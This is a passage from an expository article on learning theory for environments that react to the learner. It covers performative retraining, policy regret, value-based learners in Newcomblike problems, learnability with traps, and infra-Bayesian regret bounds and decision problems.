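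Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, where ε limits how much the next distribution changes per unit change in the model or the current distribution, and β and γ are the smoothness and curvature of the loss, as before. Without memory, εβ/γ had to be below 1. For squared error β equals γ, so memory halves the limit on ε from 1 to 1/2, and the price example shows that no weaker condition on ε would be enough.

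An institution can also leave each model in place until the data settle before refitting. This converges too, under similar conditions, but the proven bound on the number of rounds is larger. Brown and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation with three groups of 18,357 loan applicants. One group responded to the current model, and the others to the models from one and two rounds earlier. Refitting every round converged sooner, but refitting every third round usually took fewer refits. With either method, the group that reacted fastest received over 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest group during the first ten rounds.

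Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists or how sensitive it is. Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures don't need these conditions, and they also apply when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models. But their definition of stability compares a mixture with its rivals on the data that the mixture produced. When the world remembers past models, a rival used from the start might have produced a very different history.

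### Policy regret

External regret has this limitation by definition. Suppose a newspaper publishes one of ten possible forecasts each month. If it starts with one particular forecast, its readers never forgive it, and it loses one point in every later month, whatever it prints. If it starts with any other forecast, it loses nothing.

After 1,001 months, a newspaper that opened badly has lost 1,000 points. Its external regret is zero, because in each month every other forecast would have lost just as much, given what the newspaper had already printed. But it would have lost nothing if it had published any of the other nine forecasts from the beginning. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call this second comparison *policy regret*. If f_t is the loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far, and the learner chose x₁, x₂ and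 so on, its policy regret is

Σ f_t(x₁, …, x_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y).

External regret instead uses f_t(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, y) in the second sum. This describes an impossible situation, in which the world reacts to the learner's actual past actions although the learner is supposed to have played y all along. An algorithm can also do badly and still have almost no external regret, by repeatedly choosing an action that always makes every option equally bad in the next round.

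If the world's memory is unlimited, no algorithm can guarantee that its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The newspaper example essentially proves this. However the newspaper randomises its first forecast, it must choose at least one of the ten options at least 10% of the time. If readers never forgive that forecast, the newspaper loses, on average, at least 100 points in total over 1,001 months. More data can't prevent this loss, because the newspaper makes its first forecast before it has observed anything.

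The two kinds of regret can differ even when the world has no memory. In an earlier example, deploying θ produced the observation z = 0.75θ, and the only stable model, θ = 0, had the highest performative risk. A learner that always deploys θ = 0 has no external regret, but its policy regret grows by 0.25 per round. In a memoryless world, low policy regret means low performative risk, which does not require accurate predictions.

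Policy regret can be kept low if each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari take any algorithm with low external regret and make it repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m. The algorithm treats the batch as one round and receives only its average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the loss depends only on the current action, so it equals the loss that action would have produced if the learner had always used it. Longer batches reduce the share of rounds affected by the previous batch, but leave fewer batches to learn from.

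Balancing these effects gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3) for a standard algorithm with finitely many actions, compared with √T for external regret. Over a million rounds, with two actions and a memory of one round, the best batch length is about 74, and the bound on policy regret is about 0.040 per round, compared with 0.003 for external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2014 proof that the exponent 2/3 can't be improved when the learner sees only the loss of the action it took.

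Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible, so policy regret is not simply a stricter version of external regret. Suppose a learner earns nothing in a round if its previous two actions differed. If they were the same, it earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. The best constant policy earns 1/2 per round, but switching would have earned 1 each time, so this policy's external regret grows steadily. A learner can keep its external regret low only by earning almost nothing, which gives it high policy regret.

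They argue that such worlds are unlikely when the other side pursues its own interests rather than trying to cause regret. If two players in a repeated game both use no-regret algorithms that change little when the last few moves change, both also have low policy regret. Depositors and drivers may not follow such algorithms, so this result doesn't show which measure suits them.

### Learning from a world that knows your policy

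Suppose a company tests a self-driving car by choosing a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful days go better. The company then makes every car careful. Drivers learn that these cars always give way and start cutting them off. The trial was properly randomised, but it only measured the effect of driving carefully on days when other drivers didn't know to expect it.

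In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes gives $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, but agents who take only the opaque box tend to leave with much more money. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce environments that respond to an agent's policy, meaning its probabilities of taking each action, as well as to the action it takes.

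Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate of the average reward for each action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5 and the opaque box contains 10 with probability x, where x is the agent's own probability of taking one box. Taking one box earns 10x on average and taking both earns 10x + 5. The agent's overall average is

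x · 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But at every x, the learner's records show that taking both boxes earns 5 more. It therefore moves towards x = 0, where it earns only 5.

A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it uses has the highest average reward available to an agent that follows the policy. Bell and colleagues prove in general that if a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and it takes the best-looking action more and more reliably, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. If it converged to any other policy, it would eventually estimate that some other action was better. Ratifiability therefore corresponds to performative stability, and the best policy to performative optimality. If rewards depend continuously on the policy, a ratifiable policy exists by Kakutani's theorem.

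The learner may still never reach a ratifiable policy. In *Death in Damascus*, an agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. Death predicts the agent's policy, so if the agent goes to Damascus with probability x, Death also goes there with probability x. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average.

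A common kind of learner almost always takes the action that looks best and explores at random with a small probability that shrinks over time. It never tosses a fair coin between the two cities, so it can't converge to the only policy available. If it alternates and spends half its days in each city, its long-run frequencies match those of the best policy. But on any given day it is almost certain to choose one particular city, and Death is almost certain to be there, so it earns close to nothing. The averaging newspaper had the same problem under the deposit guarantee.

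Learners that randomise more smoothly, and become decisive slowly enough, do converge in experiments with a version of Death in Damascus. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions where such learners almost surely never converge, and they prove this. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose each action with equal probability, and learning pushes the agent away whenever it gets close to that policy. They suspect, but could not prove, that the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, if a loss is ten times as large as a win.

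One remedy is to estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. An agent that took one box for a month and both boxes the next month would see that the first policy earned more. Bell and colleagues mention such methods but leave open how practical they are, since there are far more policies than actions.

### Learnability as vanishing regret

Vanessa Kosoy's research programme starts from a definition that covers all these cases. An *environment* specifies what the agent observes after any sequence of actions and observations. The agent's total loss is a weighted average of its losses in each round, with round n weighted in proportion to γⁿ. As γ approaches 1, later rounds count for more. The agent's regret in an environment is its expected total loss minus that of the best policy for that environment.

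As *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains, a class of environments is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret approaches zero in every environment in the class as γ approaches 1. The agent knows the class but not which environment it is in. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) gives the usual finite-horizon version, which requires regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

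This regret is a form of policy regret, because the best policy is judged by what would have happened if the agent had used it from the start. Learnability is a property of a class of environments, so a class with only one environment is always learnable, however strange that environment is, because the agent can use the best policy for it.

*Traps*, which are actions with irreversible consequences, can make even a class of two environments unlearnable. Suppose that in one environment, opening with action A leads to the lowest possible loss forever and opening with B leads to the highest, and that the other environment reverses these results. If an agent opens with A with probability *a*, its regret is about 1 − *a* in the first environment and about *a* in the second. One of these is at least 1/2, however long the agent continues. The example of the unforgiving readers involved a trap of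 this kind.

The usual response is to exclude traps, which are situations an agent can't recover from. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) defines environments in which an agent can recover from its mistakes quickly enough. It shows that for any countable class of these environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run value in each. This condition excludes many important decisions, such as whether to issue a trial forecast that could make a bank fail, since the bank may never reopen.

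A class that contains traps can still be learnable if the agent can find out where they are before it reaches them, as a newspaper could by studying runs in other countries. Any guarantee has to assume that the agent gets enough warning, because no method of reasoning succeeds in both of the environments above. Learning theory's question therefore still applies when agents avoid a trap mainly by reasoning about it, as people have so far avoided nuclear war.

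An agent could instead minimise its average regret under a prior over environments. This is always possible in principle, but it can be computationally very hard, and its success depends on the prior. The matching-pennies players of Leike and colleagues, for example, never tested their prior belief that deviating would be disastrous. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that neither classical theory nor Kosoy's alternative has a good account of what to do when there may be traps.

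### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

The definition of learnability guarantees nothing if the true environment isn't in the class. An environment that contains the agent, or others who predict it, is usually too complicated to be in the class. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy describes the agent as "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Reflective oracles solve this by giving up computability. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, instead lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world.

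An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns each action a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It is true if the real distribution is always in the set. The agent gives no probabilities to the members of the set and judges each action by the worst of them.

Suppose one hypothesis is that at least 80% of banks survive whenever the newspaper explains its forecasts in full. The hypothesis doesn't specify how depositors behave, which may change from month to month and may depend on everything the newspaper has printed. If the hypothesis is true, the average survival rate will be at least 80% as long as the newspaper always explains its forecasts in full.

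In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), another AXRP interview, Kosoy objects that averaging over the set instead leads back to ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which gives guarantees only for environments that match the prior. Averaging all survival rates from 80% to 100% would give 90%, but with real depositors the rate could be lower.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines regret for such hypotheses. For a true hypothesis M, the regret after T rounds is T times the best per-round reward that M guarantees, minus the agent's expected total reward under the least favourable behaviour that M allows. The newspaper has no regret under the hypothesis above if 80% of banks survive, even if another policy would have saved 95%. But if the class also contains a true hypothesis that guarantees 95%, low regret requires that about 95% survive.

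This benchmark is weaker than comparison with the best policy in hindsight. It was chosen because, in some problems, regret against that policy must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The framework also requires a hypothesis to remain true after every possible history. This excludes traps that last beyond an episode, so nothing the newspaper prints this month can cancel next month's guarantee.

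Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. Their criterion measures how much regret could remain under hypotheses within distance ε of the agent's current estimate. The class is learnable if this quantity shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can estimate well enough, but not if the quantity shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

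For a finite class, they show that good enough estimation is possible with a betting market. Each hypothesis has its own bettor, and an extra one bets that rewards will be lower than estimated. The algorithm sets its estimates so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor with a true hypothesis would profit from repeated errors until it owned more than all the wealth, so the errors must be limited. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% risk of failure, their total is at most about 12, however many rounds follow. (The error in each round is between 0 and 1, and counts only how far the estimate lies outside the true hypothesis's set.)

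Their main application is to episodes in which an agent moves among S states by choosing among A actions, and nature picks the distribution of each next state from an allowed set. Over T episodes of length H, their regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so a hundredfold increase in episodes now reduces the bound per episode by a factor of 10 instead of about 4.6. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states. With rewards put on the same scale and constants ignored, it is lower only when T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions. The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can match its √T growth.

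### Newcomb's problem with sets of distributions

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* addresses predictors specifically, which these regret bounds do not, by adding a way to represent impossible events. It allows the probabilities in a hypothesis to add up to less than 1, and interprets the shortfall as the probability of a logical contradiction.

The hypothesis for Newcomb's problem works as follows.

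1. Nature chooses a prediction, "one box" or "both boxes", and fills the opaque box accordingly. The hypothesis gives neither prediction a probability.
2. If the agent's choice matches the prediction, it receives the contents. Let the loss be 0 for $1 million and 1 for $1,000.
3. If the choice doesn't match, a perfect predictor has made a mistake, which is a contradiction. All the probability disappears, so the expected loss is 0.

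The agent then looks at the worst case for each policy.

| Agent's policy | Loss if nature predicts one box | Loss if nature predicts both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

Taking one box is therefore better. Nature chooses the outcome with the largest loss, and a wrong prediction never increases the loss, so the worst case for each policy is a correct prediction. If a learner's class includes this hypothesis and the learner achieves low regret in repeated rounds, the learner must learn to take one box.

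Newcomb's problem alone is a weak test of the method. With a perfect predictor, it is equivalent to an ordinary environment where taking one box pays $1 million and taking both pays $1,000, so any learner that compares whole policies will solve it. In a harder problem, *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, provided it expects that the agent would have paid after heads. Agents who would pay gain $4,950 on average. After heads, paying looks like a pure loss, but it is still the optimal policy under the same construction.

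The method can fail when a wrong prediction concerns a choice that the agent never gets to make. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. Consider an agent that would do so, but would take both boxes if the large one were empty. Nature can leave the large box empty by predicting that the agent would take both boxes in either case. The agent then takes both, as predicted. The prediction about the full box is wrong, but the agent never sees the box full, so no contradiction occurs. In the worst case this agent gets $1,000, the same as one that always takes both boxes, so the hypothesis gives it no reason to be the kind of agent that earns $1 million.

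The condition that fails here is *pseudocausality*. A problem satisfies it if, for some best policy, every worse policy can produce an outcome that includes a choice the best policy would not have made. The article states a theorem that, under this condition, policies that are optimal in the long run for the infra-Bayesian hypothesis are also optimal for the original problem.

| Problem | Does the method find the best policy? |
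|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, where the prediction concerns an empty box | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, where the prediction concerns a full box | No |
| The same, with a predictor that sometimes fills the box by mistake | Yes, over enough episodes |

A small chance of error helps because it tests the choice that would otherwise never arise. If the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, a false prediction about the full box avoids contradiction over n episodes with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability is about 37% after 100 episodes and 0.7% after 500. Eventually nature can cause more loss by predicting correctly. Similarly, a newspaper learns about its readers by occasionally testing an unusual forecast.

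The theorem covers only policies that don't randomise, so it doesn't apply to Death in Damascus, where the best policy is a coin toss. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent that does compare randomised policies, and it found the best policy for Death in Damascus. It also solved a version of Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor and boxes containing 1 and 10, taking one box only when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%. But the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

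Another experiment shows a drawback of worst-case reasoning. In each run, an agent chose repeatedly between an option that gave a reward 70% of the time and one that gave a reward 30% of the time, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the 70% option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. A Bayesian agent started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent considered both "safe" and "risky" worlds possible without assigning them probabilities.

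| Share of worlds that were risky | Bayesian agent's initial probability of risk | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution protected it in cases where the Bayesian agent's prior was badly wrong. In the mostly safe worlds, each choice of the worse option added 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose it 99 times. Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the bounds don't establish that it learns in the sense defined above.
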